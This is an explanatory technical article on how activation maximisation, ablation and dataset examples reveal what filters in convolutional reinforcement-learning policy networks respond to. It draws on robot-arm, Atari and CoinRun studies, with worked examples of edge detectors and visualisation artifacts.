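# Activation maximisation and filter visualisation in convolutional policy networks

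## Convolutional policy networks and the experiments that examined their filters

A convolutional policy network is a neural network that turns an image into an action. The image may come from a robot's camera or a video game, and the action may be moving a joint or pressing a button. The network's first layers slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds more strongly to some patterns than to others. Training sets these numbers, so the people who train a network may not know what its filters respond to, even when it does its job well.

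Two methods can help show what a filter does. Activation maximisation synthesises the image that most excites a filter, and ablation disables a filter to test whether the network's behaviour gets worse. Both methods are older than convolutional policy networks, but few research groups have tried them on these networks. Most of the direct evidence comes from three studies published between 2018 and 2022.

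### How an agent learns to act

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by reward. The program, or agent, receives an observation at each timestep, picks an action, and then receives a number (the reward) along with the next observation. Its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule that gives each possible action $a$ a probability when the environment is in state $s$. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

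$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the episode, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the only reward is a single point for reaching a target. An agent that reaches the target on its tenth step gets a return of about 0.91, and one that needs a hundred steps gets about 0.37, so discounting favours shorter routes.

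In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. In *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues (2017) wrote that combining deep learning with reinforcement learning had made it possible to tackle previously intractable problems, such as learning to play video games directly from pixels.

Many policy networks have a second output, the value, which estimates the return still to come. The difference between the return that the agent goes on to obtain and this estimate is the advantage: it measures how much better or worse things went than the network had predicted. A network with both outputs is an actor-critic network. Two of the three studies trained theirs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that maximises

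$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

In this expression $A_t$ is the advantage at step $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the probability of the chosen action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old policy. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out well and lowers the probability of those that turned out badly. The clipping keeps each update small. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, if an action that turned out well had a probability of 0.20 under the old policy, raising it above 0.22 does not increase the objective further.

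The training objective contains no term for what any filter responds to. Training adjusts a filter's weights only to improve the outputs several layers later, so the filter may not respond to anything a person would recognise.

### From a camera frame to an action

In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016) trained a network to steer a Jaco robot arm. The network is small enough to follow from end to end, and useful to follow because Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) based their own networks on it in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*.

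A camera frame enters as three grids of 64 by 64 numbers, one grid each for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer has 16 filters. Each covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in all three colours, and so consists of 192 weights plus one constant, the bias. At any given position the network multiplies every pixel value in the patch by the weight that lies over it and adds up the products and the bias. It then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position. For filter $k$, at row $i$ and column $j$ of its output:

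$$y_k(i,j) = \max\left(0,\ b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{m}\sum_{n} w_k(c,m,n)\; x(c,\ si+m,\ sj+n)\right)$$

The $x$ are pixel values, $c$ indexes the colours, $m$ and $n$ index the rows and columns of the patch, and the stride $s$ is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions.

A hypothetical filter illustrates the formula. It has a weight of 1 for every red value, −0.5 for every green and blue value, and a bias of zero. With colour values between 0 and 1, the sum over a patch of pure red is 64. Over any even grey, the positive and negative terms cancel, giving 0. Over cyan, which is full green and blue without red, the sum is −64, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the layers above receive the same signal for cyan as for grey.

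In Rusu and colleagues' first layer, the stride is 4, so an 8-by-8 filter fits into the frame at 15 positions across and 15 down. Its 225 activations form a coarser image, the filter's channel. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, a patch that excites it in one corner of the frame excites it equally at any other position.

The second layer takes the first layer's 16 channels as input, much as the first layer took the three colour channels. It has 32 filters, each covering 5 by 5 positions in all 16 channels, and a stride of 2, which leaves 6 by 6 positions per channel. The receptive field of an activation is the part of the original frame it depends on. In the second layer it is 24 pixels wide, compared with 8 in the first, because each filter covers five neighbouring first-layer positions that lie 4 pixels apart and each span 8 pixels. A second-layer filter can therefore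 respond to an object more than a third as wide as the frame.

The second layer outputs 1,152 numbers for each frame. A fully connected layer, in which every unit has a weight for every input, reduces them to 128. These go to a long short-term memory (LSTM), a layer that carries information forward from earlier timesteps. A policy that controls a robot arm needs this memory because the gripper can block the camera's view of the target, and the current frame then lacks the information required to choose an action.

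The last layer has 28 outputs. Twenty-seven belong to the policy, three for each of nine joints. A softmax function converts each set of three into the probabilities of turning the joint one way, turning it the other way and keeping it still. During training, the agent draws its action at random according to these probabilities, which lets it try alternatives. The remaining output is the value.

The network has about 299,000 parameters, of which only about 16,000 are in the two convolutional layers. Most of the weights are in the layers that combine the filters' outputs, which is one reason a picture of a filter is not enough to show how the network uses it.

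### Training in simulation

These agents need a lot of training. Rusu and colleagues' network took about 50 million steps to master reaching for a target. That took 24 hours in a simulator on a computing cluster, and they calculated that the real arm would have needed 53 days of continuous operation. When they trained a network from scratch on the real arm, it earned no reward in about four hours.

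Simulated surfaces, lighting and physics differ from real ones, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. A policy that depends on the exact shade of grey of a simulated table may fail in front of a real one. One remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's colours, textures or physics during training so that the agent copes with unfamiliar conditions. Engineers usually make the variation as wide as they can, hoping that its range will include real conditions.

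James, Davison and Johns (2017), in *Transferring End-to-End Visuomotor Control from Simulation to Real World*, trained a convolutional network on simulated images with randomised visuals to reproduce movements that a simulator had computed. The network then controlled a real robot that found a cube, grasped it and dropped it into a basket, although it had not trained on any real images. Other researchers have randomised the physics as well. OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* describes work in which the company's researchers varied 95 properties, including the masses of the robot's parts, friction, and the delay between actions.

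A robot's network can also receive proprioception (joint positions, angles and velocities) alongside the image. Without it, the agent has to locate both its own arm and the target from the image, so its filters have to extract more information.

Dai and colleagues argue for looking inside these agents because the agents are meant for the real world and performance tests treat them as black boxes. A test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, Jaco agents trained with randomised visuals and without proprioception performed almost perfectly under randomised visuals. They reached only 65 per cent of the targets on average under the simulator's plain default colours, which should have been easier. A test can expose a failure like this without revealing its cause, but researchers with full access to the weights can at least look for the cause.

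### The three studies

Dai and colleagues examined robot arms. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Such, Madhavan and colleagues assembled a public collection of agents that play Atari video games. The third study, from 2020, examined one agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles towards a coin.

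| | Dai and colleagues | Such and colleagues | CoinRun study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a red target with a simulated arm | 55 Atari games | Collect the coin at the end of a level |
| Image input | One colour frame, 64 × 64 | Four grey frames, 84 × 84 | One colour frame, 64 × 64 |
| Convolutional layers | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Recurrent memory | LSTM | None | None |
| Training algorithm | PPO | Seven algorithms | PPO |
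| Deliberate variety in training | Target and starting positions; for half the agents, colours and textures too | None beyond the games themselves | A newly generated layout for each level |

Dai and colleagues used two robot arms because they place different demands on vision. For the Fetch, the target lies on a table within an area of 21 by 31 centimetres, and the agent directly controls the gripper's position. The Jaco's target floats anywhere in a cube 40 centimetres on a side, and the agent sets the velocities of six joints. The Jaco task is harder, particularly without proprioception, because the arm has a uniform appearance and the agent must judge positions in three dimensions from a single camera.

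The arm earns one point for coming within 10 centimetres of the target's centre, and nothing otherwise. An episode ends when the arm gets that close or after 100 timesteps. For testing, the researchers used a fixed grid of targets, 80 for the Fetch and 250 for the Jaco. They also cut the time limit to 20 timesteps, about three seconds of movement, so that an arm moving aimlessly would rarely succeed by accident.

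For each arm, they trained agents with and without randomised visuals and with and without proprioception, giving eight conditions in total. They trained five agents per condition, each from a different random seed, because the same procedure can produce noticeably different networks. In the randomised conditions, the simulator changed the colours, textures and colour gradients of the robot, table, floor and background at the start of every episode and again at every timestep, but kept the physics fixed. Only the target kept its appearance, so its red colour was one of the few reliable visual cues, which matters when interpreting the filters.

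The proprioceptive readings, 30 numbers for the Fetch and 18 for the Jaco, enter the network after the convolutional layers. The filters therefore process only the image, and proprioception can affect them only through training, by changing which image features are useful to the rest of the network. Each agent trained for up to about 20 million timesteps, which took a day on one graphics card.

This is the only one of the three studies with a controlled comparison between randomised and ordinary visuals, and much of what follows relies on it. The design has two limitations. Dai and colleagues used only the best of the five agents in each condition for the filter images and ablations, so those results come from a single network per condition. They also ran every test in simulation, without a real arm. The work first appeared in 2019, and *Neurocomputing* published Dai and colleagues' 2022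 version under the same title.

Such and colleagues assembled a collection of Atari agents trained with seven algorithms. They argued that research on Atari agents had concentrated on scores and done little to compare what different algorithms learn. Two of the algorithms, A2C and IMPALA, adjust a policy directly, as PPO does. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X instead estimate the return from each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The last two, an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm, change the weights at random and favour the changes that raise the score. The collection includes at least three independent runs of each algorithm per game.

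The researchers held the convolutional part of the network constant to make the comparison fair. It has three layers, with filters of 8 by 8, 4 by 4 and 3 by 3, and follows the 2015 design by Mnih and colleagues, whose DQN agent learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen. The input is the four most recent grey frames, which allow a network without memory to register motion. Each first-layer filter therefore has a separate 8-by-8 grid for each frame, whereas a filter in the robot study has a separate grid for each colour.

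For many networks, the collection includes copies saved at several points in training and one saved before training began. It also includes recordings of every network playing, each 2,500 timesteps long, with the hidden-layer activations. The evidence from activation maximisation is narrower. Such and colleagues applied the method only to DQN and Rainbow networks, on a handful of games, and presented the images as demonstrations of what the software could do.

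The researchers studied one game, CoinRun, in depth. The game builds a new level for every attempt, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Two small squares in the corner of the picture encode the character's speed in shades of grey, so a single frame contains what the network needs to choose among nine actions. Because the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the value output estimates the probability of finishing the level, with a discount for the time still required.

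The agent trained for around 2 billion timesteps, roughly a hundred times as many as a robot agent in Dai and colleagues' study, and after training it failed about one level in 200. Its first convolutional layer has 16 filters of 7 by 7, and the other four have 32 filters of 5 by 5. Between some of the layers, pooling merges each 2-by-2 block of activations into one number. The researchers had simplified an existing design to make the network easier to interpret, most importantly by using five convolutional layers where they might have used twelve. The methods may therefore have worked somewhat better on this network than they would on one built purely for performance.

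They also trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each set size. This is a second controlled comparison of more and less varied training, but with a different kind of variety. CoinRun rearranges familiar objects and leaves their appearance almost unchanged, while Dai and colleagues' simulator changed how the scene around the target looked.

### Visual policies in 2026

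All of these networks are tiny by present standards. Many robotics laboratories now work with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, more than 20,000 times as many as Rusu and colleagues' network. Such models usually start from networks already trained on large collections of images and text, then learn from recorded robot demonstrations. Most process images with transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. These models use convolution, if at all, only in the step that first converts patches into numbers. Small convolutional policies remain common in research on reinforcement learning itself, where Atari and similar games still serve as benchmarks and a single comparison can require hundreds of training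 runs. They also suit machines with little onboard computing power, such as small drones, and some robot policies that learn from demonstrations still use a convolutional network to process images.

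## How activation maximisation produces an image

After training has fitted a network's weights to its images, activation maximisation keeps those weights fixed and changes an image to increase a chosen activation. It does this by gradient ascent, usually starting from random noise. Each step calculates a gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. All the pixel values then move a short way in the direction of the gradient, and the calculation is repeated on the new image.

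Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. They wrote the problem as

$$x^* = \underset{x\ \text{s.t.}\ \|x\|=\rho}{\arg\max}\ h(\theta, x)$$

Here $h$ is the activation of the chosen unit, $\theta$ is the network's fixed weights and biases, and $\|x\|$ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If the norm were not fixed at $\rho$, a weighted sum would have no maximum, because doubling every pixel value doubles the sum.

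The image that most activates a first-layer filter can be computed directly from the filter's weights, without a search. Before the ReLU, the filter's activation at one position is the weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$. Among all patches of norm $\rho$, this sum is largest when the patch is proportional to the weights, so $x^* = \rho\, w / \|w\|$, which is a picture of the filter. Deeper layers have no such formula because there are nonlinear functions between them and the input.

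Erhan and colleagues tested gradient ascent on small networks trained on handwritten digits or patches of natural images. After each step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images. They ran the search from nine random starting images per unit, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. They also fed the finished patterns to other units and found that each pattern mostly activated the unit it was made for. These networks used a smooth S-shaped activation function, whereas current ones use the ReLU, and later work casts doubt on whether the search is as reliable with ReLUs.

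### The procedure for the robot networks

Dai and colleagues used this procedure for their robot-arm agents:

1. Fill a 64-by-64 colour image with random values drawn evenly from 0 to 1.
2. Enlarge or shrink the image by a random factor.
3. Shift it by a random amount (jitter).
4. Blur it slightly with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.
5. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer and average the chosen channel's activations over all positions.
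6. Calculate the gradient of this average, divide it by its own norm, and add 0.1 times the result to the image.
7. Set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Steps 2 to 7 repeat 20 times, and the last image is the result.

Steps 2 to 4 are regularisers, restrictions that steer the search towards images a person can interpret. Without them the method mostly fails. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that plain gradient ascent produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the network still responds to strongly. They link these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a network to make gross errors.

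Random scaling works against patterns that excite the filter only at one exact size, and jitter works against patterns that depend on exact alignment with the filter's positions. A pattern built from single-pixel differences usually stops exciting the filter when it is scaled or shifted, while a broad edge still excites it. Olah and colleagues found that even small random transformations help a great deal.

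Blurring removes rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels, whatever its cause. It also weakens genuine edges, which matters when the filters under study are edge detectors. The effect accumulates, so a detail that enters the image in the first iteration is blurred 19 more times, equivalent to a single blur about 4.4 times as wide. The final gradient step comes after the final blur, so any fine pattern in that last gradient remains in the finished image.

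Step 6 divides the gradient by its norm because gradients differ greatly in size from filter to filter. Each update then moves the image equally far for every filter, so the picture does not show how strongly a filter responds.

The stated step size seems too small to explain the marked differences in colour and contrast that Dai and colleagues describe between their images. Twenty steps of 0.1 can move the image by a distance of 2 at most. Spread evenly over the image's 12,288 values, that distance changes each value by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to see easily. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, also normalised their gradients but took steps of length 25, on images with about 12 times as many values. Dai and colleagues may have stretched the contrast for display or taken larger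 steps than their paper states. If they stretched each image separately, the contrast of two filter images cannot be compared directly.

Step 7, the clamping, replaces Erhan and colleagues' fixed norm and leads to a different optimum. For a single position of a first-layer filter, the best clamped patch has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. For the earlier hypothetical filter, with weights of 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue, the best clamped patch is pure red. Under a fixed norm, the best patch also has negative amounts of green and blue, which no camera can record. Clamped images are therefore easier to compare with real frames, but they don't show the relative sizes of the weights. Erhan and colleagues got worse results when they restricted the digit images to values between 0 and 1, and they argued that the restriction may be unnecessary when the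 aim is to draw something like a filter.

The regularisers in this procedure date from 2015. According to Olah and colleagues' history of the method, Nguyen and colleagues introduced blurring that year and Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced jitter. Mahendran and Vedaldi added a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In 2016 some researchers searched only among images that a second, generative network could produce. The results looked much more like photographs, but it was hard to tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the generator.

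Dai and colleagues tried several of the weaker regularisers and settled on blur, scaling and jitter. Such and colleagues used only jitter for most of their Atari images, but for some they added a total-variation penalty and an L1 penalty, which pushes pixels that do not contribute to the activation towards zero. They tuned these settings by hand for the third-layer images until the pictures looked better. This is common practice, but it makes a published image's appearance depend partly on the researchers' taste.

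### Choices that alter the picture

The same filter can produce quite different pictures depending on what the procedure maximises. It can maximise the activation at a single position, often called a neuron. For a first-layer filter in Dai and colleagues' network, only the 8-by-8 patch under that position then receives a gradient, and the rest of the frame remains blurred noise. The procedure can instead maximise the average activation over the whole channel, as in step 5, so that all 225 positions contribute and the pattern spreads across the frame. Olah and colleagues also used the channel average for most of their images.

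Another choice is whether to take the activation before or after the ReLU. After the ReLU, a position with a negative weighted sum outputs zero, and a small change to the image leaves it at zero, so that position contributes nothing to the gradient. If every position has a negative weighted sum, the whole gradient is zero and the search cannot begin, which is one way to get a blank image. Erhan and colleagues avoided the problem by maximising the weighted sum itself. The examples in the tutorial for Lucid, the software library that Such and colleagues used, do the same. Dai and colleagues' pseudocode cuts the network off at "intermediate layer" and does not specify whether the cut comes before or after the ReLU.

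ReLUs in earlier layers can block the gradient even when the activation is taken before its own ReLU. The software library `visual` works around this by replacing every ReLU module with a version that redirects the gradient for the first 16 iterations. By then the image has often changed enough for ordinary gradients to work.

Researchers can maximise either a policy's probability for an action or the action's score before the softmax. Suppose three actions have equal scores, so that each has a probability of one third. Raising one score by 2 lifts that action's probability to 0.79, but lowering the other two scores by 2 has the same effect. An image that maximises the probability may therefore show what lowers the other actions' scores. Olah and colleagues, working with image classifiers, got better images by maximising the scores.

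In the robot networks, the policy and value outputs depend on proprioception and the LSTM's hidden state (its record of earlier timesteps) as well as the image, so the procedure needs values for both when it maximises one of these outputs. Dai and colleagues set them all to zero. This is simple, but an arm whose joint positions, angles and velocities all read zero may be in a state the agent rarely or never encountered. In a separate experiment, they held the hidden state constant to test whether the agents used their memory. There they recommended average values instead of zeros, because zeros could shift the network's inputs considerably. The same concern applies to the output images, which show what increases an output under one unusual setting of the other inputs.

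### Why a single edge becomes a row of stripes

A small example shows a less obvious effect of the channel average. A one-dimensional filter with weights −1 and +1 subtracts the left pixel from the right one at each position, so it responds to a step from dark to light. Its input here is a row of six pixels, $x_1$ to $x_6$, with values between 0 and 1.

At stride 1 the filter has five positions. Without a ReLU, the sum of its responses is

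$$(x_2-x_1)+(x_3-x_2)+(x_4-x_3)+(x_5-x_4)+(x_6-x_5) = x_6-x_1$$

Each interior pixel occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and its gradient is zero. Gradient ascent darkens the first pixel, brightens the last and leaves the four in between unchanged. The filter is an edge detector, but the finished image contains mostly the original noise.

With a ReLU, only steps from dark to light count, so the cancellation is no longer complete. An interior pixel that is brighter than both its neighbours now has a positive gradient, and one that is darker than both has a negative gradient. A pixel whose value lies between its neighbours' values still has zero gradient. Random noise is full of small peaks and troughs, and gradient ascent produces stripes by making the peaks brighter and the troughs darker.

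The average response for four patterns shows how strongly the objective favours them:

| Pixels | Stride 1, no ReLU | Stride 1, ReLU | Stride 2, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

At stride 1 with a ReLU, the alternating pattern scores 0.6 and a single edge scores 0.2. The filter has only two weights and cannot detect repetition, but the alternating pattern scores higher because it contains three dark-to-light steps. At stride 2, the filter covers only the pairs of pixels 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. The alternating pattern has a full dark-to-light step in each pair, so it scores 1, the highest possible average. Shifting the pattern by one pixel reduces its score to 0.

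Much the same happens at the size of a real filter. First-layer filters in Dai and colleagues' network are 8 pixels wide with a stride of 4. If one had weights of −1 in its left half and +1 in its right half, a single well-placed vertical edge would give the full response at one of the 15 positions in a row, so the average would be about 7 per cent of the maximum. Stripes of four dark and four light pixels would give the full response at eight positions, raising the average to 53 per cent. If the average is taken before the ReLU, the weights four pixels apart cancel and the interior of the frame again has no gradient. Maximising before the ReLU helps when a filter is inactive, but it can prevent a channel-wide search from producing an edge.

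When a channel image shows parallel stripes, their direction and colours are evidence about the filter, but their repetition is not, because a filter that responds to one edge can produce a similar image to one that responds to a texture of many edges. Maximising the activation at a single position would distinguish the two, since only the texture filter's image would contain several edges within the receptive field.

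Strided convolution also adds a repeating pattern, whatever the filter detects. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explained why in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. Each pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients passed back from every filter position that covers it. If the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride, some pixels are covered by more positions than their neighbours and receive a larger gradient, in a regular checkerboard.

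The second layer of the robot network has this property, with filters 5 wide and a stride of 2. Along one dimension, its inputs lie alternately under three positions and two. In two dimensions, some inputs collect nine contributions and others four. Neighbouring inputs to this layer are 4 pixels apart in the frame, so the pattern repeats every 8 pixels. The stripes from the imaginary first-layer filter also repeat every 8 pixels, so it is risky to judge by eye whether a pattern with that spacing reflects a feature or the network's geometry. The problem can also occur when the overlap is even, as Odena and colleagues noted. In the six-pixel example at stride 2, each pixel lies under exactly one position, but the gradient still alternates between −1 and +1.

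Jitter helps because it changes which pixels fall under which weights. In the same example, without a ReLU, the gradients for the six pixels are −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1. If the filter's positions start one pixel later, the gradients become 0, −1, +1, −1, +1, 0. The two sets of gradients cancel everywhere except at the two end pixels. With ReLUs, they cancel only partially, and Dai and colleagues report that blur, scaling and jitter together did not completely remove the high-frequency patterns from their images.

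### Real frames as an alternative

Researchers can also look for dataset examples, the real observations that activate a filter most, instead of synthesising an image. Such and colleagues automated this search for their Atari agents. Their software runs recorded observations through the network and stores the chosen filter's activation map for each one. It ranks the maps by their highest activation, finds where that activation occurred, and crops the part of the observation that produced it.

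The last step relies on the receptive field. In the second layer of the robot network, neighbouring activations correspond to 24-by-24-pixel squares that start 8 pixels apart. If the highest activation is in row 2 and column 5, counting from zero, the patch covers pixel rows 16 to 39 and columns 40 to 63. In the third layer of the Atari networks, with the usual strides of 4, 2 and 1, the patch is 36 pixels wide in an 84-pixel frame. A patch that size often contains several objects, and the search does not show which of them mattered.

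Real patches can show where on the screen a filter responds, which a channel-wide synthetic image cannot do because the procedure rewards the pattern equally at every position. In an agent trained to play the submarine game Seaquest, Such and colleagues found a first-layer filter that always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen. They suggested that later filters might use it as a fixed reference point. A video of one agent's activations had also suggested that a third-layer filter tracked the player's submarine. The researchers checked this by searching for the patches that activated the filter most, and those patches did contain the submarine.

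Dataset examples also show more variety than gradient ascent, which usually returns one extreme image per filter. A search of the dataset can return quite different images that activate the filter strongly, moderately or weakly. Olah and colleagues got some variety from gradient ascent by producing several images at once and penalising similarity between them, but the penalty sometimes introduced irrelevant details.

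The main weakness of dataset examples is that they cannot separate what activates a filter from what regularly appears with it. Suppose the target is the only red object and the only ball in an agent's frames. A filter that responds to red and one that responds to round outlines will both pick out patches of the target. A synthetic image can distinguish them, because gradient ascent can make a red area without making a ball.

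Erhan and colleagues noted that it is unclear how many examples to keep for each unit and how to combine them. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, note that it can be hard to identify what the strongest patches have in common. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that if researchers keep every example above some cut-off, most may lie only just above it. A small change in the cut-off can then change which examples are selected and what the feature appears to mean.

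Policy networks have a further gap, because the agent's behaviour determines which frames exist. If an agent never reaches the later stages of a game, there are no frames from them, and a filter that responds to something in those stages will look inactive or seem to respond only to patterns that activate it less strongly. Synthetic images do not depend on where the agent has been, but they can look unlike anything it would encounter. Dai and colleagues therefore describe the two methods as complementary.

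### Changes to the method in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tackled two weaknesses of the original procedure: ReLUs block gradients, and the images look unlike real ones. In 2024, Linse and colleagues demonstrated the first by building functions whose best possible input is a plain white image, which gradient ascent fails to find. The simplest function adds up the ReLU of every pixel, with pixel values running from −1 for black to 1 for white. Any pixel that starts below zero has no gradient, so it never changes.

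A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. This keeps the gradient from becoming zero, but the search can still settle on a lower-scoring image. In one example with a slope of 0.1, a white pixel scores 0.98, a black one 0.1, and the grey halfway between them 0. A pixel that starts darker than this grey therefore moves towards black and stays there. This conflicts with Erhan and colleagues' finding that different starting images lead to much the same result, and is a good reason to run the search on a ReLU network several times.

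Linse and colleagues' remedy is to use the leaky slope only when calculating gradients, leaving the network's ordinary calculation unchanged. On ResNet18, an image classifier, this raised the average activation after 500 iterations from about 300 to 330 without regularisation, and from about 100 to 130 with it. The images also tended to look cleaner. But the altered gradient can add unrelated content. With slopes far above the best range, animal faces appeared in images for classes such as "poncho".

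*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) replaces the ReLU's all-or-nothing switch in the gradient calculation with a gradual one that depends on how far the weighted sum is from zero. The method starts from photographs instead of noise and typically takes five steps. On a photograph without an ostrich, ten steps towards the class "ostrich" added recognisable necks, eyes and beaks, whereas ordinary gradients under the same settings produced mostly noise. For a policy network, this suggests starting from a real frame and looking at what changes, which would keep the image closer to what the agent encounters.

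Other researchers kept ordinary gradients and changed how the procedure represents the image. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) adjusted the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, as Olah and colleagues had done in 2017. This changes the path of the search, and so often which local maximum it reaches, but does not move the maxima. Zhu and Cangelosi ran the procedure for 1,000 steps and applied it to intermediate layers of three convolutional classifiers and a transformer. At each step, they scaled, shifted and rotated a temporary copy of the image rather than the image itself. In Dai and colleagues' procedure, the transformed image replaces the original, so the effects of 20 rounds of resampling and blurring build up in the final picture.

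The older regularisers are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on large pixel values and total variation, and applies them to features from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder helps when one filter responds to several unrelated things, because a single picture of that filter can be a confusing mixture. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the method to image generators, using gradient ascent to adjust a generator's compressed representation of an image and then decoding the result into a picture.

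To make images look more natural, *VITAL* (Gorgun and colleagues, 2025) matches the distribution of the network's activations on the synthetic image to the distribution on real images. Two user studies found the results easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. Zhou and colleagues steered a diffusion model, a type of image generator, towards images that activate a chosen feature. Four people rated sets of images for 100 features on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO, a 2023 version of activation maximisation that borrows some of its statistics from natural images. The raters did not score dataset examples, so the ratings do not show that generated images are clearer than real ones.

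These researchers tested their methods on image classifiers, general vision models and image generators, not on policy networks. Methods that rely on natural images would need adapting, because a diffusion model trained on photographs would add content that appears in neither Atari games nor robot simulators. Such and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a generative model of Atari frames could be used instead. The altered gradients need no generator and would be easier to try, but they would not remove the stripes. In the six-pixel example at stride 1, a leaky slope of 0.1 in the gradient calculation makes the interior gradients 10 per cent smaller but leaves their signs unchanged, so the search still turns one edge into several.

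## First-layer filters as edge detectors

Activation maximisation is easiest to check in the first layer, where each filter's weights multiply the pixels directly and can be displayed as an image. In image classifiers, many of these images show edge detectors. Policy networks only sometimes learn edge or blob detectors in the first layer, and some agents play well without any. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, makes the broader claim that trained first-layer filters in convolutional networks often come to resemble such detectors, whatever the task.

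### How a filter detects an edge

An edge is a boundary where brightness or colour changes sharply. The Sobel kernel, which engineers designed by hand, detects vertical ones:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On a flat 3-by-3 patch, every pixel has the same value, so the filter's response is that value times the sum of its weights, which is zero. If the left column is dark (0) and the other two columns are light (1), the right column contributes 1 + 2 + 1 and the response is 4. If the top row is dark and the two lower rows are light, the edge is perpendicular to the one the filter detects. The middle row contributes −2 + 2 and the bottom row −1 + 1, so the response is zero.

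| Patch | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, any brightness | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, dark to light | 4 | 4 |
| Vertical edge, light to dark | −4 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge (three light pixels in the lower right corner) | 3 | 3 |
| Faint vertical edge, from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One light pixel in the middle of the right column | 2 | 2 |

The response depends on contrast and direction, so adding the same brightness to every pixel does not change it. The term "edge detector" describes a pattern that strongly activates a filter, but other patterns can activate it too. A single light pixel produces half the response of a full edge, and a gradual ramp from 0 through 0.5 to 1 produces the same response as a sharp step.

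A filter for colour images can use the grid $K$ for red and $-K/2$ for both green and blue. At an edge from black to white, the red, green and blue contributions are 4, −2 and −2, which cancel. At an edge from cyan to red, they are 4, 2 and 2, so the response is 8. This colour-opponent filter could detect the side of a red ball on a blue-green background without responding to the edges of grey shadows.

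Researchers often describe edge detectors as "Gabor-like". A Gabor filter is a wave that fades out with distance from the centre. In the form that appears in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026), the weight at a point depends on the point's distance $r$ from the centre and on its position $u = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$ along the direction in which the wave runs:

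$$G = A\, e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda} - \phi\right)$$

Here $\theta$ sets the direction, $\lambda$ the wavelength, $\sigma$ how quickly the wave fades, and $\phi$ whether the filter responds more strongly to a line or an edge. Neuroscientists use the same formula to model simple cells in the primary visual cortex. The Sobel kernel $K$ is a tiny Gabor filter, because the formula gives exactly its nine weights with $A = 4$, $\lambda = 4$, $\theta = 0$, $\phi = \pi/2$ and $\sigma$ about 0.85.

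### Weights as pictures

Researchers can view a first-layer filter by drawing each weight as a shade, with mid-grey for zero, lighter shades for positive weights and darker shades for negative weights. Drawn this way, the Sobel kernel is a dark column, a grey column and a light column, which looks like the edge it detects. The method does not work for the second layer, because those weights multiply the first layer's channels and can be interpreted only by someone who already knows what each channel represents.

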